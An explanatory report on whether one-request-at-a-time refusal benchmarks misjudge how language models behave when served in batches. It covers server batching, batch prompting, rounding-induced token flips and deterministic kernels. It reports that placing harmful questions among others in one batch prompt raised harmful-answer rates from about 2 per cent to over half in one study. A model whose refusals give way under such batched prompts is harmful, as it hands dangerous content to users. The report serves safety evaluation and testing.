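# Do single-prompt safety tests overestimate the safety of language models that are served in batches?

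## What does it mean to test a model alone and deploy it in batches?

Developers and outside researchers test whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, decline harmful requests. Most of these tests give the model one request at a time. In service, the same model often handles requests in groups, called batches, to make better use of expensive hardware or save customers time and money. Single-request tests therefore examine the model under somewhat different conditions from those in which people use it. How much this difference could matter for safety depends on what "batch" means, and people in the field use the word for quite different arrangements.

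### How a model answers, and how testers score the answer

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. It starts from a prompt, which is all the text it receives before it begins to answer, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that each new token depends on the prompt and all the tokens produced so far, and that the cycle stops when the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The model produces a refusal the same way as any other response, one token at a time, such as "I", then "can't", then "help".

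A refusal test gives a model a list of requests that it should decline, and a judge labels each response. The judge may be another model, a fixed rule or a person. In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used two public lists, JailbreakBench with 100 harmful questions and StrongREJECT with 313. They used three models as judges and took the majority vote.

Such a test produces two numbers. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The harmful-answer rate, which papers often call the attack success rate, is the share that get a response the judge labels harmful. The two need not add up to 100 per cent, because a response can be neither a refusal nor harmful. If someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house, for example, the model might misread the question and recommend a good lock, or it might write a few sentences too vague to be useful.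 A fall in the refusal rate is therefore a warning, but it does not by itself show that the model gave out anything dangerous.

### Three questions, handled in three ways

Suppose a museum uses a language model to answer visitors' questions. The museum's software puts a two-page information sheet before every question so that the model has the facts. One visitor asks when the museum opens on Sundays, another asks how much a child's ticket costs, and a third asks what a family with two hours should see.

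With server-side batching, the software builds three prompts, each with the sheet and one question, and sends each as a separate request. The requests reach the server at about the same moment, so it computes them together on the same hardware and returns three answers. The visitors do not see this, and normally the museum does not either.

The model cannot read the ticket question while it answers the one about Sundays. Tokens influence one another only in a model's attention layers, according to Hugging Face's *Continuous batching* (2025), an explanatory article from a company that maintains open-source software for running models. When the server joins several prompts into one computation, the software applies a mask to those layers that blocks every link between tokens of different prompts. The other requests can still affect the answer slightly, because the size of the batch can change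 the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers.

Operators batch requests because a single request leaves much of a graphics processor idle. For every token, the processor has to read from memory the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. With only one request, it spends more time moving data than calculating. Requests in a batch share each transfer of the weights, as Kwon and colleagues explain, so the same machine produces far more tokens per second.

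A fixed batch wastes some of that gain. The answer about Sunday hours may take only a dozen tokens while the two-hour tour takes several hundred, so the short request's place in the batch sits idle until the tour is finished. *Nightjar* (2025), a paper on faster serving, credits a system called Orca with the remedy, continuous batching. After each step of token generation, the scheduler removes finished requests and adds waiting ones. According to *Continuous batching architecture*, part of Hugging Face's software documentation, this raises throughput and shortens the average wait.

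Continuous batching also changes a request's neighbours while the model is answering it. Their number depends on how many people are using the service and how much memory their requests take up, so a tester has no single deployment batch size to copy. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, a model with 13 billion weights ran on a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. The weights filled about 65 per cent of the memory, and the stored state of the requests in progress took up close to 30 per cent. The state of one 2,048-token request could need 1.6 gigabytes, so about seven requests of that length would fit at once, or many more short ones.

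Batch prompting, by contrast, puts several questions into one prompt. The museum's software waits until it has all three questions, numbers them, and places them under one copy of the information sheet. The model reads all three and writes one response with three numbered answers, which the software separates and sends to the right visitors. Ideally, each answer would depend only on its own question, but Yue and Yao (2025) point out in *Efficient but Vulnerable* that when a model receives every question at once, one question can influence the answers to the rest.

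A batch API lets a customer submit many separate requests together, which the model provider answers later at a lower price. The museum might upload one file each night with the day's three e-mails as separate requests. Each request would contain its own copy of the sheet and one visitor's question, so the model could not read that question while answering another visitor's. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) describes using the batch APIs of OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic. For OpenAI and Mistral, the researchers uploaded a file of requests, received an identifier for it, and used that identifier to start a job.

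These arrangements can overlap. A provider may compute the requests from a batch API in server-side batches, and a customer can put several questions into each request. Hugging Face's 2025 article lists evaluation, along with public serving, as work in which engineers run many prompts in parallel, so a benchmark with one question per prompt may have run on a server that was computing dozens of prompts together. "Solo condition" therefore has to mean one question in the prompt when the subject is batch prompting, and one request on the server when the subject is server-side batching.

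### Who puts several questions into one prompt

Busy services ordinarily use server-side batching, whereas batch prompting, which puts several questions in one prompt, is a deliberate choice. The case for it goes back to *Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023), which observed that most of a typical prompt was not the question. At the time, users commonly put worked examples before each question to show the model what a good answer looked like, and they paid for those examples again with every call. With *b* questions in each prompt, *N* questions need only *N*/*b* calls, so the examples are sent *N*/*b* times instead of *N*.

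Cheng and colleagues used 12 worked examples in each prompt. If each example and each new question counts as one unit of text, a prompt with one question uses 13 units. A prompt with six questions uses 18, or 3 per question, which is a little less than a quarter as much. In their experiments on ten datasets, mostly with OpenAI's Codex model, putting six questions in each prompt reduced tokens and time by up to a factor of five.

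Accuracy held up unevenly across the ten datasets. With the best batch size for each, the change ranged from a gain of 3.0 percentage points on one set of arithmetic problems to a loss of 4.0 on another. Accuracy usually fell as the number of questions per batch grew, and at six it dropped markedly on four of the five datasets for which Cheng and colleagues plotted the trend. The setting with the largest saving was not the one with the best accuracy.

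Newer models seem to cope better, at least with simple work. In *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, Qu, Madden and Li (2026) tested five commercial models on five tasks in which a database system asks the same question about each document in a collection, such as whether a film review is clearly positive. Putting several documents in one prompt cut total waiting time by a factor of between 1.5 and 14, with no measured loss of accuracy. The saving now came from a different source than in 2023, the fixed delay on every call to a commercial service. That delay was about one second for Google's Gemini-3-Flash, so sending a hundred reviews one after another added roughly a hundred seconds, whatever their length. Qu and colleagues recommend eight documents per prompt, which captured a median of 89 per cent of the possible time saving.

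Qu and colleagues report that most database systems of this type still send one document per prompt, out of concern for accuracy. One of them, Lotus, gets its speed from sending many single-document requests in parallel, which the server can then batch. In two others, DocETL and SEMA, the number of documents per prompt is a setting to tune. Yue and Yao list further uses of batch prompting in table processing, summaries of medical conversations and tasks that combine text with images. They also imagine a service centre that combines questions from several customers into one prompt. This happens in the museum example, where the visitor who asked about Sundays would have no way to know that the prompt also contained strangers' questions.

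Accuracy on film reviews is weak evidence about refusals. A model can classify a hundred reviews correctly and still respond differently to a harmful request when the prompt contains other questions.

### The solo-batch gap

The solo-batch gap is the difference in a model's harmful-answer rate when it receives the same harmful requests in batches and alone. It is calculated as the batched rate minus the solo rate. A positive gap means that the solo test overestimates the model's safety in service, and a negative gap means that the test underestimates it.

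Suppose a model receives the same 500 harmful requests in the solo and batched conditions. In the solo condition it refuses 470, gives 10 harmful answers, and produces 20 responses that are neither, so its refusal rate is 94 per cent and its harmful-answer rate is 2 per cent. In the batched condition it refuses 455, gives 25 harmful answers, and again produces 20 responses that are neither. Its harmful-answer rate is now 5 per cent, a gap of 3 percentage points between the two conditions. An evaluator who ran only the solo test would have reported two-fifths of the true harmful-answer rate in service. If the batched result were instead 440 refusals, 10 harmful answers and 50 responses that are neither, the refusal rate would be 6 points lower than in the solo condition, but the gap in harmful-answer rates would be zero.

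In both conditions, the denominator of the harmful-answer rate is the number of harmful requests. It excludes harmless questions in the same batch prompt, because a tester could otherwise lower the rate by adding more of them.

### Less repeatable is not the same as less safe

Batching makes individual answers harder to reproduce, a problem that engineers have known about for longer and that is easy to confuse with a gap in safety between single-prompt tests and batched deployment. Even with greedy decoding, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token, the same prompt can produce slightly different answers at different times. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that nearly all model services vary in their output mainly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size with it.

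That claim is about repeatability, and a claim about safety also requires knowing which way the answers change. For a fixed list of requests, the gap is the number of answers that become harmful in the batch, minus the number that stop being harmful, divided by the length of the list. If 15 answers out of 1,000 change in each direction, 30 have changed and the gap is zero. If all 30 become harmful, the answers are equally repeatable, but the gap is 3 percentage points.

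In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) distinguished whether server-side batching makes models less repeatable from whether it makes them less safe. He gave models the same prompts under different serving conditions and counted flips, or changes in the response's label. A flip is unsafe if a refusal becomes compliance and safe if the reverse happens. Across 15 models, he counted 81 unsafe flips and 159 safe ones. Batching made those models less repeatable and, on these counts, if anything slightly more likely to refuse. In a separate experiment with continuous batching, however, there were few flips and most were unsafe.

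Some apparent flips are scoring errors rather than changes in behaviour. Kadadekar checked 63 candidate flips from an earlier experiment by hand and accepted only 17 as real. The other 73 per cent were errors in the automatic scoring, for example where the model had refused both times but in different words. He was the only reviewer, so the exact proportion is uncertain, but counting every changed label as a safety failure can overstate the problem.

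A solo test can also overestimate a model's safety when the model's answers are perfectly repeatable. A model might give the same refusal every time a question is asked alone, and the same harmful answer every time the question appears in a certain batch prompt. Batch prompting changes the model's input text, so there is no reason to expect its effects to be small or to cancel out. With one prompt template, Kim and colleagues found harmful-answer rates on JailbreakBench of at most 2 per cent when questions were asked alone and more than half when they were asked in a batch.

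## Why do safety benchmarks usually present one prompt at a time?

JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, the two lists Kim and colleagues used, are designed for asking one question at a time. HarmBench and AILuminate, two other benchmarks for refusal, use the same format. The reasons have more to do with scoring than with how companies run their models.

Benchmarks begin as lists of requests. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains a table of 100 rows, each with one harmful request, its category and its source. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 requests, of which 110 come with an image and another 100 with a passage of background text, so a prompt can be long and still contain only one request. The background text places the harmful intent in a realistic setting, which makes attacks substantially more successful, according to *A Systematic Review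 of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026).

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) criticized an earlier collection of 38,961 exchanges partly because it contained whole conversations instead of individual questions. For their own list of 313 requests, they kept only those that the latest models from the major providers refused. That choice affects any later measurement of the solo-batch gap, because if models already refuse nearly every request when asked alone, batching can raise the harmful-answer rate much more than it can lower it.

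### Labels and blame

To judge a response, a benchmark has to pair it with the request it answers. JailbreakBench uses a language model, Llama-3-70B, as its judge. The judge's prompt has space for one request and one response, and the judge replies "safe" or "unsafe". It is instructed to label a response safe if it is irrelevant to the request. Suppose a batch prompt holds ten questions, and the tester's software splits the response wrongly, so that a harmful answer to question 3 is paired with question 4. The judge should then mark the answer safe because it is irrelevant to question 4, and the harmful answer won't be counted.

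The StrongREJECT score also assumes one request and one response. The judge decides whether the model refused (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing the response is, on scales that run from 0 to 1 after conversion. The score is then

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A response that refuses seven questions and answers three has no single value for "refused".

Researchers have also checked their judges on single prompt-response pairs. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 such pairs. Llama-3-70B agreed with the experts 90.7 per cent of the time, against 56.0 per cent for a rule that looked for set phrases. Neither figure measures how well a judge would handle a ten-part response. A batched response normally contains text that answers other requests, and Mazeika and colleagues found that many judges from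 earlier work were unreliable on a set of awkward cases that included harmful text answering a different request from the one under test.

With one request per prompt, testers can also trace a failure to its source. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics, that grades each system overall and on 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons counts a violating response under the category of the prompt that produced it. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this can put a response in the wrong category even with one request, since a prompt about defamation may produce a response that contains no defamation but helps someone commit a crime. If the prompt held ten questions, any of the other nine might have contributed to the failure. The tester would have to rerun the question alongside different ones to find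 out.

### Statistics and comparability

Souly and colleagues calculate the precision that 313 prompts give. In the worst case, half the scores are 0 and half are 1, so the variance is 0.25. The margin of error at 90 per cent confidence is then 1.64 × √(0.25/313), or about 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That formula assumes that the scores are independent. Scores from one batch prompt may rise and fall together, for instance because the model sometimes refuses the whole prompt. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between their scores. With ten questions per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the margin grows to about 0.078. If all ten scores always moved together, 313 questions would provide only as much information as about 31 independent observations,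 and the margin would be roughly 0.15. To make this correction, a tester first has to estimate the correlation.

Scores also have to be comparable across models, and small differences in procedure can prevent that. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. Researchers had overlooked the limit on how many tokens the model may write. Under the older scoring rules, changing this limit alone could change the harmful-answer rate by up to 30 per cent, so *HarmBench* fixes it at 512.

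JailbreakBench limits each response to 150 tokens by default. If a tester used batch prompting to ask ten questions at once, the answers would average 15 tokens each, about one short sentence, so the tester would have to raise the limit. The tester would also have to standardise the number of questions, their order, the mix of harmful and harmless ones, and the instructions around them.

### The chatbot as the model case

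Testing one prompt at a time also resembles how people use the product that AILuminate covers, a general-purpose chatbot to which one person sends one message. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a single exchange lets evaluators precisely assess immediate dangers. They acknowledge that it misses hazards that emerge in long dialogues, risks that depend on earlier turns, and the cumulative effect of repeated use. They do not mention prompts that combine questions from several people. That omission is understandable in a benchmark for chatbots, but MLCommons also offers its grades to companies that build products on top of models, and these are the companies that decide whether to use batch prompting.

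JailbreakBench could include a batch prompt, but only as an attack. Chao and colleagues define the goal of a jailbreak as finding any string of tokens that leads the model to fulfil a given harmful request, so a batch prompt that draws out a harmful answer fits the definition. In the museum example, though, the museum's software and other visitors would supply the text around a harmful question, so the person who asked it would not have needed to know any trick.

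### What the four protocols fix

| Benchmark | Requests per prompt | Decoding | Other conditions fixed or recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues | One, sometimes with background text or an image | Greedy | 512 tokens per response |
| JailbreakBench, from Chao and colleagues | One | Greedy | 150 tokens per response by default; system prompts; date and type of inference for leaderboard entries |
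| StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues | One | Main text gives no temperature for the main comparison | Scoring instructions for the judge |
| AILuminate, from Ghosh and colleagues | One | The settings that the vendor presents by default or recommends | System prompt, weights and safety features, for results that a developer advertises |

These conditions do not include server batch size. The "batch size of 512" in JailbreakBench's paper is a setting in one attack's search procedure and is unrelated to serving.

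The formula for the harmful-answer rate in *HarmBench* includes the model, the prompt and the number of tokens, but has no term for the other requests on the server, which makes them easy to overlook. Mazeika and colleagues assume that greedy decoding makes each response deterministic, so one run per prompt is enough. That assumption does not always hold. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same prompt three times at temperature 0 and got three different responses, although all three began alike and none was of practical use.

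### Separate prompts, shared servers

The JailbreakBench library accepts a list of prompts in one call. It can send them to a hosted service or run the model locally through vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Kadadekar gave vLLM lists of prompts to make sure that the server batched them. A researcher who gives JailbreakBench a list of prompts and runs the model through vLLM is also using server-side batching, even though each prompt holds one question.

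The speed of some tests also suggests that several prompts were processed at once. Souly and colleagues report that they could run and score a dozen jailbreak methods on their whole list of 313 prompts in about 15 minutes from a local machine. That requires 3,756 calls to generate the responses and at least as many to judge them, or more than eight calls per second. At one second per call, roughly the fixed delay that Qu and colleagues measured for one commercial model, the calls would take over two hours if they ran one after another, so they must have overlapped. How many of them shared a batch depended on the provider's servers.

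AILuminate's official list has 12,000 prompts. If each response took five seconds, sending them one at a time would take almost 17 hours, so testers have a strong incentive to send many at once. MLCommons tested some systems through their vendors' public interfaces, where testers don't control how many other customers are using the same servers.

Safety tests are usually run without recording the server-side batch size, which differs from the changing batch sizes used in production. Kadadekar observes that evaluators usually hold the serving configuration fixed and treat it as background.

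Chao and colleagues give a rough idea of how much serving arrangements can matter. For some models, attack success rates measured through the hosting company Together AI differed from those on a local machine by at most 1 to 3 percentage points, a net change of one to three answers on a list of 100 requests. They did not isolate the cause, and the hosted system may have differed in hardware or software as well as batch size. They accept results from either arrangement but prefer local runs, and the leaderboard lists the type of inference used for each entry.

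The judge that labels each response is usually also a language model on a server. Chao and colleagues note that GPT-4's judgments are known to vary even with a fixed random seed, so the same response can get different labels.

### Where disclosure rules stop

The AILuminate paper comes closest to addressing the problem. Its appendix contains an early, shorter version of BenchRisk, a catalogue of ways in which benchmarks can mislead people. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) traces that catalogue to problems that the makers of MLCommons' first safety benchmark found in their own work. One entry concerns testing under conditions that do not match deployment, such as different temperature, iteration or context-window settings. MLCommons' remedy is to test with the options that a vendor presents to users by default or recommends for the purpose. Users normally do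 not see server batch size as an option, so the remedy does not cover it.

MLCommons also restricts what developers may advertise. A product's system prompt, weights and safety features must match those in the test, and a developer who adds a new system prompt must present the product as untested. This rule would cover batch-prompting instructions in the system prompt, but it doesn't clearly cover the same instructions in the user's message, even though the model would read several questions at once in both cases.

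### Why keep the solo test

Researchers need a solo test to calculate the solo-batch gap. If a model gives harmful answers to 5 per cent of requests in batch prompts, batching may be the cause, or the model may do the same when it receives each request alone. Kadadekar's paired design uses the same kind of comparison, with each prompt as its own control.

Putting one question in each prompt and running one request at a time on the server also removes the part of the serving stack that varies most from minute to minute. Two laboratories with the same model, hardware and software then have a good chance of getting the same result. But testing this way is slower. At five seconds per response, StrongREJECT's 313 questions would take only 26 minutes, but the full AILuminate list would occupy a machine for most of a day.

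The solo test leaves out how close the model came to complying, as well as the effects of both kinds of batching. If one model refuses all 100 requests in JailbreakBench by a wide margin and another only just refuses them, both will have a refusal rate of 100 per cent. Kadadekar is concerned with prompts near the boundary between refusing and complying, where an ordinary change in serving conditions may turn a refusal into an answer.

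## How can other requests on the same server change an answer?

When a server processes requests in batches, the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of rounded numbers. This slightly changes the results, even though the model doesn't use the content of other people's requests. When two candidates for the next token have almost the same score, the small difference can change which one the software picks.

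### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits for most of the numbers in a language model, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits, rounds after every addition, and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, it gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and the same thing happens when it adds the second 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

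Graphics processors do the same thing in binary. Models commonly run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which stores 7 binary digits of precision, while float16 stores 10 and the 32-bit format float32 stores 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In bfloat16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, but adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives exactly 1. In float32, both orders give the same result.

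### From batch size to a different order

At each step of token generation, the software puts the numbers that represent each request's latest token into one row of a matrix. It then multiplies this matrix by much larger matrices of the model's weights. A request processed alone makes a matrix with one row, and 32 requests processed together make one with 32 rows. Each number in the result is a sum of thousands of products. Mathematically, the result for one row does not depend on how many other rows there are.

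In practice, batch size does change how the additions are grouped, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains. A graphics processor has many cores that work at once. When the batch is large, each core can compute its own part of the result and do every sum in that part from start to finish. When the batch is small, this would leave many cores idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores and adds their partial sums at the end, which regroups the additions as in the three-digit example. For very small batches, the software may also switch to a different hardware instruction, which adds numbers in its own order.

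The attention layers, which let a token draw on earlier text, have the same problem. If a request has 1,000 earlier tokens and the software splits the work among four cores, each core handles 250. In a larger batch, fewer cores may be free for each request, so each core handles more tokens. The lengths of other people's prompts can matter too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the group behind the serving program SGLang, gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens each and a limit of 8,192 tokens per round of processing. The first round processes all of the first prompt and the first 2,192 tokens of the second, so the point where the second prompt is cut depends on the length of the first.

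The operations that a model uses to generate text normally avoid adding results in order of arrival, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests again should return the same answers. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. Many engineers had thought that answers change because cores finish in an unpredictable order and the processor adds their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues attribute the order of summation to this kind of scheduling, in a passage that Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes.

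The content of the other requests seems to matter little. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) usually filled each batch with copies of one prompt. When they used a mixture of maths problems instead, batching changed the model's choice of token at 0.53 per cent of steps, up only slightly from 0.48 per cent.

### The logit gap

The model's score for a possible next token is its logit. The logit gap, *g*, is the score of the model's first choice minus the score of its second:

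*g* = (highest logit) − (second-highest logit)

Suppose batching changes the gap between those two scores by *δ*, which may be positive or negative. The two tokens swap order if *g* + *δ* < 0, which means that batching raises the second choice relative to the first by more than the original gap, *g*.

In an invented example, the two highest-scoring first tokens for a harmful request are "I", which would begin "I can't help with that", and "Sure", which would begin an answer. When the request runs alone, "I" scores 12.52 and "Sure" scores 12.50, so *g* is 0.02 and the model starts to refuse. In a batch, different rounding lowers the score for "I" by 0.02 and raises the score for "Sure" by 0.01, so *δ* is −0.03. "Sure" now leads by 12.51 to 12.50, so greedy decoding picks it and the model continues from there. If the solo scores had been 15.00 for "I" and 9.00 for "Sure", the same shifts would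 have left a gap of 5.97 and the model would still have started to refuse.

If no score moves by more than *ε*, the gap between the first and second choices can shrink by at most 2*ε*, because the first choice's score can fall by *ε* while the second's rises by *ε*. The first choice therefore stays the same at any step where the gap is wider than 2*ε*.

Yuan and colleagues show a near-tie between two words in a model's answers to the same question on two different set-ups. On the first, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On the second, the order reversed, with "have" at 46.65 per cent and "know" at 46.64 per cent. The logit gap, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, was about 0.12 on the first set-up and almost zero on the second.

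Greedy decoding makes this effect easy to see because it always picks the most probable token, so a tiny change in the probabilities can change the answer. Many services instead draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. When two tokens are almost equally probable, either may then be chosen, even if the request is alone on the server. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the change in set-up would have lowered the chance of "know" by about three percentage points under random sampling. A tester who runs such a request only once may miss a harmful answer because of the random draw, whatever the batch size.

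### How often tokens reverse

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, recorded the first choice of next token by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, at 32,640 positions in fixed passages of text. They ran each passage alone, then alone a second time, and then in a batch of 32. In float16, batching reversed 62 choices, or 0.19 per cent. The second solo run reversed none, which supports Thinking Machines Lab's account. A tester who repeats a solo test to check whether the results are stable may therefore get perfect agreement and learn nothing about batching.

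All 62 reversals happened where the logit gap was below 0.05. Only 1,405 positions, or 4.3 per cent, had gaps that small, and more than 95 per cent of those kept their order. Batch size hardly mattered between 2 and 64. The typical shift in the gap varied by 3 per cent over that range, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics.

Numerical precision mattered far more. In a separate comparison on one type of processor, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no reversals in float32, 45 in float16 and 320 in bfloat16, again out of 32,640. The smallest possible shift in the gap was eight times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, as expected because bfloat16 has three fewer binary digits of precision.

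The effect disappeared at some text lengths. With passages of 512 tokens in bfloat16, batches of 8, 16 and 32 all gave exactly the same gaps as solo runs. With 384 tokens, a batch of 32 changed nothing, but batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap at about 54 per cent of positions, usually by too little to reverse it. The software happened to use the same order of summation as in solo runs for some combinations of batch size and text length, but not for others. A tester who used only 512-token passages could wrongly conclude that batching never affected the server's results. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty warn against using these lengths as a remedy, because which lengths remove the effect depends on the model, the processor and the software version.

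A model with half a billion weights is tiny by current standards. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found reversal rates of 1.04 and 0.42 per cent in two models with about 7 billion weights, but they loaded the weights in a compressed 4-bit form that itself alters the arithmetic. Chu and colleagues provide better evidence on larger models. They tested five models with between 1 and 14 billion weights on two sets of maths problems and one of programming tasks, all in bfloat16. They compared each batched answer with a reference run that was unaffected by batch size, and counted only steps before the two answers first differed, because after that point the model is continuing two different texts. Between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent of those steps reversed.

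For the four ordinary models, the new token was one of the two leading candidates in 94 to 99 per cent of reversals. The figure was 70 per cent for the fifth model, which was trained to reason at length before it answers, so fewer of its reversals can be described as two leading tokens trading places.

The limit of 0.05 does not apply to these models. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, the largest change in any leading score of Llama-3.1-8B was typically 0.33 and reached 0.91. They built a checker that recomputes every step with a gap below a set threshold. To make every answer match the reference, they had to raise the threshold from 2 to 4 for that model and to 16 for the reasoning model. Reversals at such wide gaps are rare, but a refusal with a gap of 0.1 or even 1 might still be reversed.

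### Why wording changes more often than refusals

A reversal rate below 1 per cent per token is still enough to change at least one token in a large share of answers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned the instruction-following version of their small model on school maths problems and had it answer 256 new ones, alone and in batches of 32, in bfloat16. The two answers differed in at least one token for 53.8 per cent of the problems. About 197 of some 30,000 steps reversed, or 0.66 per cent, and answers averaged 119 tokens. If each step independently had a 0.66 per cent chance of reversing, the share of answers with at least one reversal would be 1 − 0.9934¹¹⁹, or about 55 per cent, close to the measured 53.8 per cent.

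Batching has more chances to change an answer when the answer is longer. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-weight reasoning model on 500 maths problems under 12 set-ups, allowing answers of up to 32,768 tokens. More than 90 per cent of the answers diverged somewhere in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 per cent in float32. These figures don't isolate the effect of batching, because the set-ups combined two types of processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes, and none used a batch of one.

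Yuan and colleagues suggest that small errors build up as an answer gets longer. Chu and colleagues looked for this build-up in the stored state of each request and did not find it. The difference between the batched run and the reference stayed flat until the first reversal, when it jumped, by a factor of more than 40 in one model. This suggests that a longer answer is more likely to diverge simply because it contains more near-ties.

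Most divergences don't change the substance of an answer. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B-A22B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other eight said "New York City". A similar change in a refusal might turn "I can't help with that" into "I can't assist with that", and a judge should give both the same label.

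A reversal can change the label only at a step where one candidate leads towards refusing and the other towards complying. Most of these steps probably come early, because a refusal is usually clear from its first few words. If the first five tokens determined the label and each had the 0.66 per cent chance of reversal from the maths test, about 3 per cent of responses would have a reversal in those tokens, compared with 55 per cent in the whole answer. Even fewer labels would probably change, since some early reversals would only swap one polite opening for another. Plainly harmful requests may also have wide gaps between the top two candidates at the start, which would make reversals less likely. In the fine-tuned maths model, half of the reversals happened at gaps of 0.125 or less, although half of all steps had gaps above 6.

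This argument is weaker for reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens about a request before they reply. A reversal early in that reasoning could change whether the model refuses. The maths results suggest that such a change is possible but much less common than a change of wording. More than 90 per cent of the reasoning model's answers diverged on the 500 problems, but its accuracy varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point. On a harder set of 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, or nearly three problems.

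Rounding depends on the digits in a calculation, not on what the tokens mean, so it gives no general reason to expect more flips towards compliance than towards refusal. A test can still record more unsafe flips than safe ones if models already refuse nearly all of its requests when each is sent alone, as with StrongREJECT, because few answers are left that could flip to refusal.

### Making the answer independent of the batch

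Engineers can remove the effect by using batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a program that carries out an individual operation on a graphics processor, and a batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations that involve long sums. For normalisation, which keeps a layer's numbers within a workable range, one core always handles a request's whole sum, even if that leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, the software uses one fixed arrangement for every batch size, which made the operation about 20 per cent slower than the standard library. For attention, a single core would take too long over a long text, so the software splits the text into groups of a fixed size and lets the number of groups vary. A text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three groups of 256 and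 one of 232, however many cores are free.

With these kernels switched on, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. LMSYS built on the same work to give SGLang a deterministic mode, which it tested with Qwen3-8B. In 50 trials of one prompt at varying batch sizes, the normal mode produced three or four different answers, depending on the attention software, and the deterministic mode produced one. Kadadekar had also reproduced label changes on a small set of sensitive prompts, and switching on vLLM's batch-invariant mode removed all of them (see the next section).

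Deterministic modes are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in its normal mode. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42, still 62 per cent longer than the normal mode. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent with its two faster attention programs. At that rate, an operator would need roughly a third more hardware to serve the same traffic. In 2025, LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

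vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page in the program's current documentation, describes the feature as a beta version that operators have to switch on and that may reduce performance. It lists several dozen models on which the developers have verified the feature. An operator still has reason to check it on the exact model and hardware in use. When Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, a student seminar report, tried vLLM's first implementation, none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant on their machines. They had not tested the model for which the developers originally claimed success.

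Higher precision is another option. Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in float32. It reduced the share of diverging answers to below 3.4 per cent, but cannot eliminate them because the order of summation can still change. On the hardware that Chu and colleagues used, LayerCast more than quadrupled the running time of every model with 7 billion weights or more. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method called ReproFuse that also fixes the order of summation, and claims that it adds less overhead than LayerCast.

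MarginGate, a system by Chu and colleagues, saves time by running the fast, batch-sensitive calculation first and repeating a step deterministically only if the logit gap is small. For Llama-3.1-8B, it had to repeat 18.6 per cent of steps to make every tested answer match the reference. This added 29 per cent to the running time with 8 requests in a batch and 74 per cent with 64, so it saves less time on the busy servers that benefit most from batching.

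Training can make near-ties rarer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty for small gaps when they fine-tuned their maths model. This cut reversals from 197 to 128 and the share of diverging answers from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. The remaining reversals happened at gaps as wide as before, because training had not changed the hardware's arithmetic.

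### Mixture-of-experts models

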